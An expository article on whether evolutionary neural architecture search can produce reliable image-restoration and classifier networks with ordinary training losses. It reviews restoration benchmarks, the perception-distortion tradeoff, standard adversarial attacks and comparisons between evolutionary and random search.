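# Whether evolutionary architecture search can produce reliable neural networks without specialised training objectives

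## What does an evolutionary search choose, and what does training still decide?

Evolutionary architecture search designs neural networks automatically. A program proposes many designs, trains each one on a task, scores the trained networks, and makes new designs by altering those that scored well. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) traces automated design to the late 1980s, when one of the earliest attempts used an evolutionary algorithm. Most work since then has aimed at accuracy. Engineers who want a network to be reliable in another sense, such as being hard to fool, usually change how they train it.

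The suggestion that a good design might replace a special training method comes from research on image restoration, the repair of noisy or partly erased pictures. Suganuma, Ozay and Okatani (2018) reported in *Exploiting the Potential of Standard Convolutional Autoencoders for Image Restoration* that evolved networks trained with a plain squared-error loss beat networks trained with more elaborate losses. Whether this result carries over to other kinds of reliability depends on what a search can change in a network and what it has to leave to training.

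### Architecture, weights and training loss

An image network passes an array of pixel values through a series of layers. In a convolutional layer, small grids of numbers called filters slide over the array, and each filter produces a new array that records how strongly each spot matches the filter. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, how many filters each layer has, how large the filters are, and which layers feed into which. Some architectures include skip connections, which carry a layer's output past one or more layers to a later one. The architecture does not include the weights, which are the numbers inside the filters. A single layer of 64 filters, each 3 by 3 and reading three colour channels, has 1,728 weights, and whole networks have millions.

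Training sets the weights. It starts from random values and computes a training loss, one number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the direction of change that would lower the loss. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. In restoration the ordinary loss is the squared error between the restored image and the original. For a network D with weights θ, damaged images yᵢ and originals xᵢ, Suganuma and colleagues minimised

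$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|} \lVert D(y_i;\theta) - x_i \rVert_2^2$$

over the training set S. Classifiers ordinarily train on cross-entropy, which grows as the probability that the network gives to the correct class shrinks.

Architecture and loss can vary independently. An architecture can behave quite differently when trained with a different loss, and many architectures can be trained with the same loss. It therefore makes sense to ask how much of a network's good behaviour comes from each.

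### The parts of a search

An earlier survey with the same main title, *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), divided the subject into search space, search strategy and performance estimation, and later writers have mostly kept this division.

The search space is the set of designs that the search may produce. Suganuma and colleagues allowed only symmetric networks, in which the second half mirrors the first. Each layer had 64, 128 or 256 filters, of size 1×1, 3×3 or 5×5, with or without a skip connection, which makes 18 kinds of layer. The first half could have up to 20 layers, and there are about 10²⁵ designs at that maximum length alone. Even so, the people who defined the space had made many of the design choices before the search began. White and colleagues write that a small space with many hand-picked choices makes strong designs easy to find, while a large space of more basic parts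 takes longer to search but may contain something new.

The search strategy determines which designs to try next. Options include evolution, random sampling, reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimisation. "One-shot" methods merge searching and scoring by training a single oversized network that contains every candidate design.

An evolutionary search gives each candidate a score, called its fitness. The obvious way to measure fitness is to train the candidate fully and test it on data not used in training. This takes a lot of computation, so most searches cut the training short. Suganuma and colleagues trained each candidate for 20,000 steps and the final winner for another 500,000. Such a search ranks briefly trained networks, and the ranking may change with longer training.

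### One generation, step by step

The simplest evolutionary scheme in this literature is the (1+4) strategy, in which one parent produces four children and the best of the five becomes the next parent. Suganuma and colleagues used it, and *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) used it to search for classifiers that resist attack.

Suppose the task is restoration and the fitness is PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures in decibels how close a restored image is to the original (higher is closer). The scores here are invented. The parent is a six-layer network that scored 27.4 dB. The program copies its description four times and makes random changes in each copy:

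- Child A gets larger filters in its second layer.
- Child B loses a skip connection.
- Child C gains a layer.
- Child D has 64 filters in its third layer where the parent had 128.

Each child then trains separately on the same images with the same squared-error loss. Afterwards, each restores a set of validation images, which it has not trained on, and the program scores the results at 27.1 for A, 25.9 for B, 27.8 for C and 27.3 for D. Child C beats the parent and replaces it. The next four children will be variations on C's design, and each will need its own training.

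If no child had beaten 27.4, Suganuma and colleagues' program would have kept the parent. The program stores each design as a grid of 60 possible layers, most of which are not on the path from input to output and so don't affect the network. When a generation brings no improvement, the program alters some of these unused entries. This doesn't change the network, but the next mutations start from a different grid.

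Each run lasted 250 generations and trained 1,000 child networks. Other evolutionary searches keep a larger population, combine two parents, or discard the oldest design instead of the worst, but they follow the same cycle of varying, training, scoring and selecting networks.

When one design narrowly beats another, the difference may be due to chance. Initial weights and the order of the examples vary between training runs, so the same design trained twice gets two different scores. Valentim and colleagues trained their best evolved design ten times with different random seeds, and its accuracy under a simple attack varied with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Child C's lead of 0.4 dB could come from a better design or from luck.

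### Loss and fitness are different quantities

White and colleagues write the whole problem as one optimisation nested inside another:

$$\min_{a \in A}\; L_{\text{val}}\big(w^*(a), a\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_{w}\, L_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

Here a is an architecture from the search space A, and w*(a) is the set of weights that training finds for it. Training adjusts the weights of a fixed architecture to minimise L_train. The search changes the architecture to minimise L_val, evaluating each candidate with its trained weights. L_train and L_val need not measure the same thing.

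In the restoration work, fitness was a rescaled version of the training loss, computed on different images. The fitness measure was PSNR, which for pixel values between 0 and 1 is 10·log₁₀(1/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error, so an MSE of 0.001 corresponds to 30 dB. A designer could instead move the special requirement from training to selection by keeping the ordinary loss and using a different fitness measure, such as the share of images that a classifier still gets right under attack.

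Fitness can also take more forms than a training loss, because selection needs only a score, while gradient descent needs a loss with a usable slope. The score can be a count of correct answers or the number of arithmetic operations that a network needs. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this independence from gradients among the main attractions of evolution for robustness and safety problems. A search can also use several scores at once, either by combining them into one number or by keeping every design that no other design beats on all of them.

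However, fitness gives much less precise control than the loss. The loss acts on every weight at every training step, whereas fitness acts once per candidate, after training, and only determines whether a design is kept or dropped. Rewarding resistance to attack in the fitness can therefore select designs that ordinary training happens to leave less fragile than their rivals, but it cannot make any particular network more resistant. The search fails if the search space holds no such designs, or if every candidate scores zero and they cannot be ranked. Valentim and colleagues chose a weak attack for their fitness to avoid having every candidate score zero.

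### Two things called "adversarial training"

Two different specialised objectives in this literature are called "adversarial training". Suganuma and colleagues use the term for the method behind generative adversarial networks. One network restores images while a second, the discriminator, learns to tell restored images from real ones. The restoring network's loss falls when the discriminator misclassifies its images as real. This objective is meant to make the restored images realistic and involves no attacker.

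In the literature on attacks, the same phrase means training on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that the network gets them wrong. Dong and colleagues give the standard form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

For each image x with correct label y, an attack searches for the permitted alteration δ that most increases the loss ℓ. Training then adjusts the weights θ of the network f to lower the loss on the altered image. From here on, "adversarial training" means only this procedure, and "discriminator loss" refers to the other method. The distinction matters because the 2018 claim that restoration networks can do without "adversarial training" is about discriminators and has no bearing on whether an evolved network can withstand an attacker.

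### Three arrangements

With loss and fitness separated, the studies fall into three arrangements.

| Arrangement | How each candidate trains | What selection rewards | What a reliable result would show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fitness, ordinary training | Squared error or cross-entropy on unaltered data | Accuracy or PSNR | Reliability can come as a by-product of good design | Suganuma and colleagues on restoration |
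| Special fitness, ordinary training | The same | A score that includes the special requirement, such as accuracy under attack | Some architectures have the property without a special loss | Valentim and colleagues, the *NERO-Net* search |
| Special fitness, special training | A loss or procedure aimed at the requirement, such as adversarial training | A score that includes the requirement | The combination works; the architecture's share remains unclear | Searches that train every candidate on adversarial examples |

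Only searches that use ordinary training directly test whether a search can replace a specialised objective. In *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches*, Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2022) criticised searches for resistant networks because they often include adversarial training, which hides what the architecture contributes. They objected similarly to including resistance in the fitness, but that objection seems to address a narrower question. If the fitness rewards resistance, the result can't show that evolution produces resistant networks unprompted, but the architecture could still be credited because the weights come from an ordinary loss.

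Real studies don't always fit the table neatly. Many retrain the winner of a search by another method, so the training during the search and the training before the final test need separate labels. The *NERO-Net* search also evolved the optimiser, batch size and learning rate, which are parts of training but not of the loss. Dong and colleagues describe searches that evolve the loss function itself. These searches count as special training because the resulting network still depends on a purpose-built objective.

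### What "reliable" can mean

A restoration network is reliable if its output is close to the true image. Closeness has two parts, because an image can be close pixel by pixel and still look blurred, or look sharp and show the wrong content. For classifiers, reliability covers at least four further properties. Resistance to attack means correct answers on inputs that someone has altered to cause errors. Corruption robustness means correct answers under accidental damage such as noise, blur and compression. A calibrated network is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Fairness has many definitions. A modest one is class balance, which means that the network does not do much better on some categories than on others.

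In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured nine qualities, including these, on 326 publicly available image classifiers. Resistance to attack had no statistically significant correlation with corruption robustness or calibration. In 11 matched comparisons, adversarial training raised the share of accuracy that survived attack from 0.12 to 0.52, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82% to 74% and class balance fell from 0.80 to 0.78. A long training recipe known as A1, applied to 19 architectures, raised the share of accuracy that survived attack from 0.12 to 0.47 but lowered the share that survived corruption from 0.50 to 0.06.

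Hesse and colleagues found, though, that most of these qualities improve together across the whole collection, and that more accurate models tend to treat classes more evenly. They also warn that each measurement is only a proxy for the quality itself. This suggests that a search that succeeds on one property may or may not have helped with another, so each property has to be measured.

### How the attacks work

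Resistance to attack needs the most care to measure, because the result depends on how strong the attack is. Here the attacker has full access to the network and succeeds by causing any wrong answer. The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much the attacker may alter an image. It usually caps the change to each colour value (the L∞ norm), commonly at 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual 0–255 scale. Some studies instead cap the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images (the L2 norm), often at 0.5 with values scaled from 0 to 1.

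Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It is training turned around. Training holds the image fixed and moves the weights to lower the loss; FGSM holds the weights fixed and moves the image to raise it:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

If a pixel's red value is 120 and the gradient there is positive, however small, a higher red value increases the loss, so the attack sets it to 128. If the gradient is negative, the attack sets it to 112. A value of 250 with a positive gradient would become 258, which is not a valid colour value, so the attack clips it to 255. The attack applies the same rule at once to all 3,072 values in a 32-by-32 colour image.

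FGSM takes one step, on the assumption that the slope at the original image stays the same all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If the step size is 2, a quarter of the budget, the red value may range from 112 to 128 and starts at a random point in that range, such as 125. One upward step brings it to 127. Another would bring it to 129, so the attack caps it at 128. By then the other pixels have changed too, so the gradient may have changed sign, and the next step may lower the red value to 126.

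PGD is a much stronger attack than FGSM. In 2022 experiments, Valentim and colleagues attacked a hand-designed network trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network correctly classified 94.78% of the test images when they were unaltered, 28.85% under FGSM, and 0.02% under ten steps of PGD without its random start.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, and an image counts as correct only if the network withstands all of them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the cross-entropy, and the other uses a different loss to push the network towards particular wrong classes. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square, tries random square patches and uses no gradients. This helps against gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the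 network's gradients don't lead an attack to them.

Every attacked accuracy is an upper bound, since a better attack might find errors that the attacks used had missed. The figure is also ambiguous unless its denominator is stated, because some published papers divide by all images and others by only the images the network classified correctly before the attack. If a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and 450 of those are still classified correctly under attack, its attacked accuracy is 45% calculated the first way and 50% the second.

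## Did evolved networks beat networks trained with a discriminator at restoring images?

By 2018, training with a discriminator had become common in image restoration. Suganuma and colleagues asked whether the discriminator mattered more than the architecture or the choice of loss. They dropped the discriminator, kept the plain squared error and used evolutionary search to choose the architecture. Their networks scored higher than two discriminator-based methods in all nine tests of inpainting, which means filling in missing parts of an image. However, the scores measured pixel-by-pixel closeness, which squared-error training also optimises, so part of their advantage may come from the match between the loss and the metric.

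### The networks and their rivals

The inpainting tests used 64-by-64 images of faces from CelebA, cars from Stanford Cars, and house numbers from Street View House Numbers (SVHN). The researchers removed a square block from the centre, 80% of the pixels at random, or half of the image. For a second task, denoising, they added random noise to greyscale photographs.

All the evolved networks were convolutional autoencoders. The first half, the encoder, condenses the image into smaller or more abstract arrays, and the second half, the decoder, turns these back into an image. The decoder mirrored the encoder, so only the encoder had to be specified. The search represented it as a grid of 3 rows and 20 columns. Each of the 60 cells holds two integers. One selects one of the 18 permitted kinds of layer, and the other identifies the cell that supplies the layer's input, which must lie within the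 previous five columns. A final entry identifies the cell that ends the encoder. To build the network, the program follows the references from that cell back to the input image and turns each cell along the way into a layer.

In a mutation, each integer has a 10% chance of being replaced by a random permitted value. If only unused cells change, the program mutates again until the network changes. A new layer type alters one layer, while a new reference can reroute the path and swap several layers. The search started from the smallest possible network, a single layer and its mirror image. On four GPUs, its 250 generations and the winner's longer final training took about three days for inpainting and four for denoising.

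One of the best networks for faces with a missing centre has seven encoder layers. Four of them have skip connections to their mirror layers in the decoder. The other three each halve the resolution, so the image shrinks from 64 by 64 to 8 by 8 before the decoder enlarges it. With the decoder's seven layers and an output layer, the network has 15 layers.

The two rival methods use a discriminator in different ways. The context encoder (Pathak and colleagues, 2016) is a single network that fills the hole directly, and its training loss is the sum of a reconstruction error and a discriminator loss. In *Semantic Image Inpainting with Deep Generative Models*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2016) first train a generator and a discriminator on undamaged images, until the generator can turn a random list of 100 numbers into a plausible picture. To repair an image, they search for the list whose picture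 best matches the surviving pixels, with a penalty for pictures that the discriminator scores as unrealistic, and fill the hole from that picture. This latent search needs no damaged images in training, so one generator can serve for any kind of hole, whereas the context encoder and the evolved networks both train on damaged images.

### The inpainting scores

The table gives PSNR scores in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which a gain of 3 dB halves the mean squared error and a gain of 10 dB divides it by ten. The evolved networks' scores are averages over three separate searches.

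| Images | Missing part | Context encoder | Latent search | Evolved network | Lead over the better rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Centre | 28.5 | 19.4 | 29.9 | 1.4 |
| CelebA | Random pixels | 22.9 | 22.8 | 27.8 | 4.9 |
| CelebA | Half | 19.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 1.2 |
| Cars | Centre | 19.6 | 13.5 | 20.9 | 1.3 |
| Cars | Random pixels | 15.6 | 18.9 | 19.5 | 0.6 |
| Cars | Half | 14.8 | 11.1 | 16.2 | 1.4 |
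| SVHN | Centre | 16.4 | 19.0 | 33.3 | 14.3 |
| SVHN | Random pixels | 30.5 | 33.0 | 40.4 | 7.4 |
| SVHN | Half | 21.6 | 14.6 | 24.8 | 3.2 |

The abstract of the 2018 study includes two of these comparisons, both with the latent search on images with random missing pixels. The evolved networks scored 27.8 dB against 22.8 dB on CelebA, and 40.4 dB against 33.0 dB on SVHN. The CelebA lead is large, reducing the typical error from about 18 steps on the 0–255 colour scale to about 10, but most of the other leads are much smaller. The median lead over the better rival is 1.4 dB, or 28% less squared error, and the lead on faces with a missing centre is the same.

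Suganuma and colleagues point out that the scoring should favour the two competing methods, which copy the surviving pixels into the result unchanged and so can only make errors inside the hole. The evolved network is not given the hole's location and has to reproduce the whole image.

The competing methods' scores are less reliable than they appear in the table. Suganuma and colleagues reran the context encoder but took the latent search's PSNR from Yeh and colleagues, whose own test of the context encoder gave quite different results. On CelebA centres, the context encoder scored 21.3 dB in Yeh and colleagues' test and 28.5 dB in the rerun. On SVHN centres, it scored 22.3 dB in their test and 16.4 dB in the rerun.

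This might be partly because one group averaged the error over the missing pixels only and the other over the whole image. Averaging over the whole image raises PSNR by 6 dB if a quarter of the image is missing, 3 dB if half is missing and 1 dB if 80% is missing. In the rerun, the context encoder's score on CelebA rose by 7.2 dB for centres, 4.4 dB for halves and 2.3 dB for random pixels, each 1.2 to 1.4 dB more than the averaging would account for. The changes on Cars follow the same order. This explanation is only a guess from the arithmetic, and the SVHN results don't fit it. If it is right, the latent search's scores in the table are up to 6 dB too low. The evolved networks would still win eight of the nine tests, but they would narrowly lose the one on cars with random pixels missing.

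The largest lead in the table, on SVHN with a missing centre, deserves the least weight because something may have gone wrong in the context encoder's rerun. On SVHN, the encoder did 5 dB worse with a missing centre than with half of the image missing. On the other two datasets it did better with a missing centre, as one would expect.

### Denoising had no discriminator to beat

The denoising tests compared the evolved networks with BM3D, a classical algorithm that doesn't use a neural network, and two hand-designed networks, RED and MemNet. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the added noise on the 0–255 pixel scale.

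| Method | PSNR at σ = 30 | PSNR at σ = 50 | PSNR at σ = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM3D | 27.31 | 25.06 | 23.82 |
| RED | 27.95 | 25.75 | 24.37 |
| MemNet | 28.04 | 25.86 | 24.53 |
| Evolved network | 28.23 | 26.17 | 24.83 |

The evolved networks beat MemNet by 0.19 to 0.31 dB, which corresponds to 4% to 7% less squared error. MemNet is slightly ahead at the lowest noise level on SSIM, a measure that compares local patterns instead of single pixels. The best evolved network has 15 layers, compared with 30 for RED and 80 for MemNet, so the search found a simpler design that worked at least as well.

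Comparing the evolved networks with RED and MemNet doesn't test whether restoration needs a discriminator. Suganuma and colleagues present those two as new architectures and describe other methods that were trained with a discriminator. Only the inpainting tests support their claim that restoration can do without one.

### Why squared-error training suits PSNR

Suppose the surviving pixels show that a missing pixel must be either black (0) or white (1), with equal probability. A network that predicts 0.5 is always off by 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25. A network that guesses 0 or 1 at random is off by 1 half the time, so its squared error averages 0.5, which is twice as much, or 3 dB worse. However, its guesses look like real pixels, while the grey prediction does not, because no original has a grey pixel there.

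For whole images, too, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the originals that could have produced the damaged image, weighted by their probability. Averaging several plausible hairstyles, for example, produces a blur. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) showed this with noisy pictures of handwritten digits. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error was blurred and looked unlike any digit in the collection.

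They separate two qualities of a restoration method. Distortion is the average difference between the restored image and the original. Perceptual quality is how closely the restored images, taken together, resemble real ones, whether or not each matches its own original. It can be measured by how often an ideal judge could tell restored images from real ones. If p_X is the distribution of real images and p_X̂ that of restored images, the judge succeeds with probability

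$$p_{\text{success}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\text{TV}}(p_X, p_{\hat X}) + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where d_TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. At 0 the judge can do no better than toss a coin.

Blau and Michaeli prove that, beyond a certain point, no method can lower distortion without worsening perceptual quality. This holds for any measure of distortion, so replacing the squared error with a more sophisticated comparison to the original doesn't remove the tradeoff, although it may reduce it.

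The proof applies to any architecture, so it limits what a search can achieve. Where several fills are plausible, a better architecture trained with squared error gets closer to their average, which is more accurate but still blurred. Selecting by PSNR favours the same average, because PSNR is squared error on another scale. The search in the 2018 study therefore could not make ambiguous fills realistic.

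For squared error, the price of realism has a ceiling. Blau and Michaeli show that a method can achieve perfect perceptual quality at no more than twice the minimum squared error, which is a loss of 3 dB. It does this by picking at random among the possible originals according to their probability, like the network that guesses 0 or 1. Freirich and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, studied the shape of the curve between the two extremes. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026), a recent paper on ways of moving along this curve, credits them with the exact formula:

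$$D(P) = D^* + \big(\max\{P^* - P,\; 0\}\big)^2$$

D* is the smallest possible mean squared error. P is the distance between the distributions of restored and real images, here the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other. P* is the value of P for the method that achieves D*.

In the black-or-white example, D* is 0.25 and P* is 0.5. Perfect realism means P = 0, and the formula gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the same as the calculation above. A method can close half of the gap by predicting 0.25 or 0.75 at random, which gives 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.3125 and lowers PSNR by just under 1 dB. The first steps towards realism therefore reduce PSNR less than the last ones.

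A discriminator loss is one way to make this trade. The usual training loss is

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{distortion}} + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{discriminator}}$$

and the weight λ determines how much accuracy to give up. Blau and Michaeli trained digit denoisers with values of λ from 0 to 0.3, and the results went gradually from blurred and accurate to sharp and inaccurate.

### Which leads could the loss explain?

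The context encoder trains with a loss of this form, so it may lose some PSNR by design. Its deficit on faces and cars is 1.2 to 1.4 dB when the centre or half of the image is missing. This is well below 3 dB, so the discriminator loss could in principle account for all of it.

In practice it probably accounts for less. By the formula, an ideal method that lost 1.3 dB would have closed at least 59% of the gap in realism. The context encoder doesn't seem to have gained that much realism. Yeh and colleagues describe its fills as blurry or unrealistic, especially for irregular holes, and attribute its good PSNR to training on squared error. Either its architecture was worse than the evolved ones, or the discriminator loss reduced its accuracy without adding much realism. We can't tell which from the scores, because the 2018 study always changed the architecture and the loss together.

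The trade-off alone can't explain the leads above 3 dB, since an ideal realistic method would never fall that far behind. Two of the three largest leads are for random missing pixels, where PSNR is also a fairer measure. Yeh and colleagues object to using PSNR for large holes, where the original is only one of many valid answers, but accept it as more meaningful for scattered pixels, because the surviving pixels tightly limit what the missing ones could be. The trade-off therefore casts the least doubt on the comparisons in the 2018 abstract.

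Factors other than the discriminator loss could well explain why the rival methods do badly on scattered pixels. The latent search can only produce pictures its generator can make from 100 numbers, and Yeh and colleagues concede that the generator is too small for complex scenes. They also say that the context encoder first fills the missing pixels with the mean colour and may then treat real pixels of a similar colour as missing.

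The evolved networks, however, had a fairly easy task. When 20% of the pixels survive at random, about 83% of the missing ones have at least one surviving neighbour, so much of the work is interpolation. Skip connections help with this because they carry detail from the early layers to the output, and Suganuma and colleagues found one at the first layer of almost all their best networks. It is therefore plausible that the architecture contributed to the results, but the task left little ambiguity for the training objective to resolve.

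### An accurate blur or a convincing guess

Suganuma and colleagues defended judging restored images by pixel accuracy, though they knew that many researchers preferred to judge them by appearance. They argued, first, that the right measure depends on the purpose, since photo-editing software should produce realistic pictures while "pure" restoration should recover the actual pixel values. Second, ratings by human viewers are hard to reproduce, particularly when the differences are small. Third, their own networks sometimes produced the sharper images, mainly when the missing pixels were scattered.

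They also admitted that their fills tend to be less sharp when a whole region is missing, and printed several blurred examples. In theory, squared-error training should produce this blur. Their best counter-argument is that, on the house numbers, the rivals produced either illegible digits or sharp images of the wrong digits, while the evolved networks usually recovered the right ones.

Yeh and colleagues aim to fill large holes with realistic content rather than to recover the original image. In one of their examples, the context encoder's fill has visible flaws, but its PSNR is 1.73 dB higher than that of their method. Their fill looks natural but gives the person a different hairstyle, which lowers its PSNR.

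Each position seems reasonable for its own uses. For someone who needs to read an address, a sharp but wrong digit is worse than a blur because the picture gives no sign of the mistake. Squared error was already the right objective if reliability means staying close to the true image, and the 2018 study shows that good architectures make it work well. The study offers little evidence that architecture can replace the discriminator if reliability also means looking real.

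### What later restoration networks use

van Wyk and Bosman (2018), in *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search for Image Restoration*, came closer to isolating the architecture. They compared evolved networks with a hand-designed one, a modified version of the widely used U-Net, and trained both with squared error. There were six tasks, among them denoising, deblurring and super-resolution (enlarging a small image), all on 64-by-64 photographs. The evolved network matched the U-Net on super-resolution, with 23.73 dB for each. On the other five tasks it was 1.3 to 5.3 dB worse.

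Using different networks with the same loss changed the score by several decibels. This supports the view that design matters a great deal, but doesn't show that evolution designs better networks than people do. However, the search had only two hours on one GPU, whereas Suganuma's inpainting networks took about three days on four GPUs. The search also covered a much wider space, with many kinds of layer and several optimisers. Van Wyk and Bosman emphasise that their networks were much smaller than the U-Net and expect a larger budget to close the gap.

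*The Third Challenge on Image Denoising at NTIRE 2026* (Paudel, Van Gool and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 20 teams removed strong noise (σ = 50) from colour photographs. Teams were ranked by PSNR, and their networks could be any size. The winning score was 29.90 dB, which isn't comparable with the 2018 figures because the images differ. Several leading teams trained with very simple losses. The absolute error in the table is the average size of the pixel differences, without squaring.

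| Rank | PSNR (dB) | Network | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.89 | Restormer | Squared error |
| 4 | 29.87 | UnifyFormer | Absolute error |
| 5 | 29.80 | Restormer and SCUNet | Absolute error |
| 6 | 29.77 | Restormer, XFormer and SCUNet | Absolute error |
| 17 | 28.24 | FLUX.2 diffusion model, then Restormer | Diffusion loss, then a smoothed absolute error |

The third-placed team used a wavelet-based loss, which emphasises fine detail but still compares the result with the original. The 17th-placed team used a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to turn noise into images. The winners, who combined the outputs of three existing networks, write that diffusion models still lag behind on this task because denoising should recover the original instead of guessing possible details.

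The 2018 claim has held up well on losses, since a plain pixel loss is still enough to get the best PSNR in denoising. But the leading architectures since then were designed by hand, and most of them are transformers, which weigh information from across the image instead of relying only on small filters. Training data also made a large difference. The fifth-placed team started from networks that others had trained. Further training on 800 images made these networks slightly worse, while further training on about 85,000 images raised their validation PSNR by about 3.2 dB, more than most of the leads in the 2018 inpainting table.

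*The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that ranked entries separately for accuracy and for realism. The top PSNR was 33.73 dB. The teams in second and third place for realism both started from large generative models and included a discriminator loss in their training. Their PSNR was 25.61 and 25.70 dB, about 8 dB below the top. In theory, perfect realism only has to lower PSNR by 3 dB, so real methods can lose much more than the theory requires. (The third-placed team also trained on kinds of damage that the test images didn't have, which may have lowered its PSNR further.) Leads above 3 dB in the 2018 study therefore may not all be due to architecture.

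The team SamsungAICamera won both rankings. Its network combines a transformer with a module based on NAFNet, a hand-designed convolutional network from the 2022 paper *Simple Baselines for Image Restoration*. The team first trained with pixel and wavelet losses, then added to its training loss the six automatic quality measures that make up the contest's realism score. Its win for realism therefore also depended on a specialised objective. The results table lists the PSNR under one track and the realism score under the other, so it is unclear whether the same set of images earned both.

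The team that placed fourth for PSNR came 23rd for realism, which it attributes partly to leaving such quality measures out of its loss. But the team that placed third for realism added a loss to improve one of these measures and found that it could introduce false textures. That team says its images looked better in practical use without the added loss.

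## How much of the result is owed to evolution?

An evolved network can do well for reasons that have little to do with evolution. The researchers may have defined a search space in which most designs are good. They may have used a better training recipe than their rivals. Or they may have tried so many designs that one was bound to do well, however they picked them. Evolution contributes only the extra gain from building new designs out of earlier winners instead of drawing them at random.

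### What the restoration study left out

A chain of comparisons would separate these causes for the 2018 inpainting result. Every network below except the context encoder would be trained in the same way as the evolved networks.

| Comparison | What the difference would measure |
|---|---|
| A hand-designed autoencoder against the context encoder | What the training and a plain autoencoder achieve without a search |
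| The average random design from the search space against the hand-designed autoencoder | The search space |
| The best of 1,000 random designs against the average one | The number of designs tried |
| The evolved design against the best of 1,000 random ones | Evolution |

Suganuma and colleagues tested only the context encoder and the evolved networks, which are the two ends of this chain. On faces with a missing centre, they scored 28.5 dB and 29.9 dB respectively, and any of the four causes could account for the difference.

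The paper reports no random search over the same space. Such a search would have given 1,000 randomly drawn designs the same brief training, then given the best one the same long final training. A final score near 29.9 dB would have shown that random sampling finds such designs as well as evolution does, while a score near 28.5 dB would have shown that the space needs a guided search.

The study also reports no hand-designed autoencoder with the same inpainting training. If a symmetric network designed by hand had also beaten the context encoder, most of the improvement would be due to the squared-error training and the skip connections. The closest network in the study is RED, which is also symmetric with skip connections, but it isn't tested on inpainting. Its denoising scores come from the MemNet paper, so its training may have differed.

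The evidence is indirect and comes only from faces with a missing centre. Suganuma and colleagues varied the number of children per generation from 1 to 16 and found little difference in the final PSNR. With one child, the search and final training took 1.68 days on one GPU, about a seventh of the GPU time of the standard setting, and the resulting network scored about 0.1 dB lower, at 29.80 dB. If this search also ran for 250 generations, it trained 250 networks instead of the standard 1,000, so quadrupling the number of designs seems to have improved the result very little.

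The five best designs scored 29.91, 29.91, 29.89, 29.88 and 29.63 dB, although their filters differ a good deal in number, size and order. If many different designs are about equally good, a random search is more likely to find one of them. But these five are the best the searches produced, so we can't infer from their scores how bad a typical design in the search space is.

The grid that encodes the designs may also have shaped the result. The search could have produced encoders with anywhere from one to 20 layers, and the five best have six to eight. Because a cell's input can come from at most five columns back, a path whose steps were chosen evenly at random would move about three columns at a time and pass through about seven layers. The researchers' choice of grid may therefore explain this depth as well as selection does.

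Suganuma and colleagues found that higher mutation probabilities gave better networks in the early generations, but lower ones eventually overtook them. At a high mutation probability a child keeps little of its parent, so the search is more like random sampling. Inheritance therefore seems to have helped, although they show the comparison only as curves on validation images.

### Evolution against random search

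Researchers have run some of the missing comparisons for image classifiers. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018), Real, Aggarwal and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each on CIFAR-10, using the same code to build, train and score networks. They used the NASNet search space, in which every network is a stack of small blocks called cells and the search designs just two kinds of cell. Each run trained 20,000 small networks, which took 450 GPUs about a week.

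Their evolutionary method kept a population of 100 networks. At each step it drew 25 at random, mutated the best of them and discarded the oldest network in the population. It improved faster than reinforcement learning at first but ended at about the same accuracy. Both beat random search. The researchers then enlarged the top designs from each run and trained them for 600 epochs (passes through the training data). The evolved networks were still more accurate than the randomly found ones and used a similar amount of computation.

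Real and colleagues show the random-search results only in graphs. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), which introduced the search space, reports that the best network found by reinforcement learning beat the best from random search by over 1% on CIFAR-10 with equal computation. In this space, then, guided search works better than random search, and evolution works about as well as reinforcement learning, its main alternative.

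The size of such a lead depends on how thorough the random search is. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, pointed out that two well-known methods had been compared with random searches of only one and 24 designs on CIFAR-10. Their own random search tried over 700 designs by stopping the weak ones early. Every design was trained for one epoch, the best quarter went on to four times as much training, and so on. In another version, they used one large network with shared weights to score random designs, then trained the best ones from scratch.

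The main comparison was with DARTS, a one-shot method that chooses a design by gradient descent. All four searches in the table used the DARTS search space.

| Search on CIFAR-10 | Average test error |
|---|---|
| Earlier random search, 24 designs | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping, over 700 designs | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% |

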